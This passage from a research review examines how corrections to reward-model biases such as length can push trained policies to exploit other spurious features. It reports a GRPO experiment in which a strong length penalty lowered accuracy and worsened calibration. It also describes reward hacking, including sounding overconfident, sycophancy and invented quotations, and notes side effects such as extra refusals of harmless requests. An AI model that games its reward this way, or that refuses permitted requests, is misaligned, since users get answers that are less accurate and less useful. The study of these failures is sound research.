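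A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcome of a correction by measuring the true reward and every listed spurious feature on answers from the policies optimised before and after it. This is true almost by definition, because these measurements determine the outcome. It is also hard to do in full, since a judge has to stand in for the true reward.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n or brief reinforcement learning from at least two unrelated starting policies. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the reward scores. If the true reward falls, they should also try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version does better, the full correction was too strong. If no version helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

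### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, with four runs for each of three length penalties. The reward was the score from Skywork V2 Llama 8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens in the answer. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on factual questions from TriviaQA, which it answered in its own words. For TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct.

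| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26 points | 25 points | 30 points | 41 points |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

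Without a penalty, training left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the length penalty caused the decline. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% at λ = 0 to 65% at λ = 8. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. The gap grew mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

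Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, which this reward model already scored poorly. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the trained policy earned more reward by sounding confident. They also tested the policy on stated probabilities but trained it on ordinary instructions, where an answer can sound confident without giving a number. They did not check whether the policy refused to answer more often, which could also lower accuracy.

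A useful control would be to train with the length penalty and no reward model. If accuracy fell just as much, the cause would be the penalty itself rather than the reward model's preference for confidence. The result would then count as overcorrection or damage to the policy.

The strongest penalty also overcorrected the length bias. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. A penalty of λ = 4 was enough to reverse this, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. Clear harm appeared only at λ = 8, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can have serious side effects, but weaker evidence that removing a mild length bias does.

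Results from other groups are mixed. In 2025, Miao and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with PPO on three other language models and a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. This suggests that exploitation can persist after a length correction, though Miao and colleagues did not compare refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

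*side effects of length penalty in rl*, a blog post on work by Luc Feron and a co-author, reports milder effects. They used GRPO with a length penalty to train Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics. On a test that adds hints to MMLU questions, the models' written reasoning became more faithful, meaning it better reflected what had determined the answer. They found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing that greatly concerned them. Mathematical answers are easier to check than open-ended ones, so this result doesn't contradict the experiment with the Skywork reward model.

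Li and colleagues found in 2023 that training an image classifier not to rely on one known shortcut made it rely more on another. That training changed the network's own sensitivities, whereas a fixed correction to a reward model leaves its other weights the same and the policy changes instead.

### Length and sycophancy

A length correction could also affect sycophancy if length and sycophancy are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a correlation in 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than answers that did not (95% interval 109 to 140).

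If the same pattern holds in a policy's own answers, rewarding brevity could make endorsement more common. But the dataset, from an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, also contains the models' separate, simple verdicts, and sycophancy in those verdicts was not reliably linked to length. The result is only a correlation, and the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy. The direction of the relationship may also vary between tasks. Lamparth and colleagues cite a paper by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or wordiness increased both.

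Lamparth and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that the link reverses direction when human and AI judges disagree. The current version of the paper no longer includes this claim.

### Two published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also test two length corrections from the previous section and report the results separately for each reward model. The first correction is the hidden-state method by Fein and colleagues. The second, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), uses a smooth curve to predict the score from the answer's length, then subtracts that prediction from the actual score. The test used best-of-64 on prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

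The correlations in the table are between length and score among answers to the same prompt. The win rates compare the corrected reward model's choices with the original's, after adjusting for the judge's preference for length. A win rate below 50% means the correction made the choices worse.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After Huang | After Fein | Win rate, Huang | Win rate, Fein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
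| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve nearly eliminated the correlation across all prompts combined, but it reversed the correlation within prompts for all three Skywork models. On school mathematics problems, the curve also lowered the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI's model chose from 71.5% to 67.9%. A developer who checked only the combined correlation would have missed both problems.

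Even the correlation within prompts does not predict the outcome well. The smallest Skywork model had the largest reversal, yet its win rate was slightly better. The worst win rate in the table was for AllenAI's model after the correction by Fein and colleagues, which had brought its length correlation almost to zero.

These results show that corrections can fail, but not whether exploitation shifted to another feature, because the researchers did not measure any other spurious feature of the chosen answers. The comparison between the two methods is also not independent, since Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the hidden-state correction. The researchers did not tune the curve for each reward model. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues found that the curve raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models and improved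 policies trained with DPO.

### How often does substitution do harm?

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning, including both of these corrections. None had enough evidence to establish success by the review's definition.

| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Methods |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but other spurious features were not fully measured | 12 |
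| No separate estimate of the correction's effect on true reward | 13 |

In two of the five cases, the only evidence of harm comes from the best-of-n tests above. In another, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, and the win rate on a summarisation task fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting of β. In a fourth, Bu and colleagues balanced the training data by length, and the resulting policy won 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 45%. Neither study measured other spurious features, so the policies may have shifted to exploiting another feature, or the length correction may have been too strong.

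The review shows a gap in the evidence rather than a high rate of failure, and its standard is strict. In the 2026 version of the Crome paper by Srivastava and colleagues, for example, Crome raised the AlpacaEval win rate of policies trained with DPO from 52.4% to 59.9%. In a separate best-of-n test, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points. A side effect this small could turn a success into a contaminated success, but few developers would reject the correction because of it.

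The linear Gaussian model can roughly predict when a correction will do harm. At a fixed β, removing a bonus for a feature lowers the true reward if the feature accompanies quality in the starting policy's answers, and raises it if the feature accompanies poor quality. Developers can estimate this correlation with a gold reward before training. Length often accompanies useful detail, so length corrections need particular care. Part of any loss in true reward may come from weaker optimisation, which developers can check by comparing the policies at equal KL divergence.

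### Correcting several features at once

In the first example, removing both the length and confidence bonuses gives the best possible gain, while removing only the length bonus makes things worse. Correcting several features together can therefore keep the policy from exploiting one in place of another. This works fully only if the correction covers every spurious feature that matters and the estimated weights stay accurate for the answers the policy learns to write.

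Neither condition is easy to meet. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a joint correction fitted on fixed answers can fail on the policy's answers for the same reasons as a correction for one feature. Even a test on the policy's answers can only rule out substitution among the features it measures, and the Skywork model in their experiment has many others that a policy could exploit. An independent audit of 17 suspected biases found 10 that raised the Skywork model's score but that an AI judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials.

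*BiasReducer* criticises existing editing methods for applying a fixed correction to a bias chosen in advance. A method that chooses corrections adaptively could cover more features, but developers would still have to test it on answers from an optimised policy. They would also have to repeat the test whenever they change the starting policy, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another.
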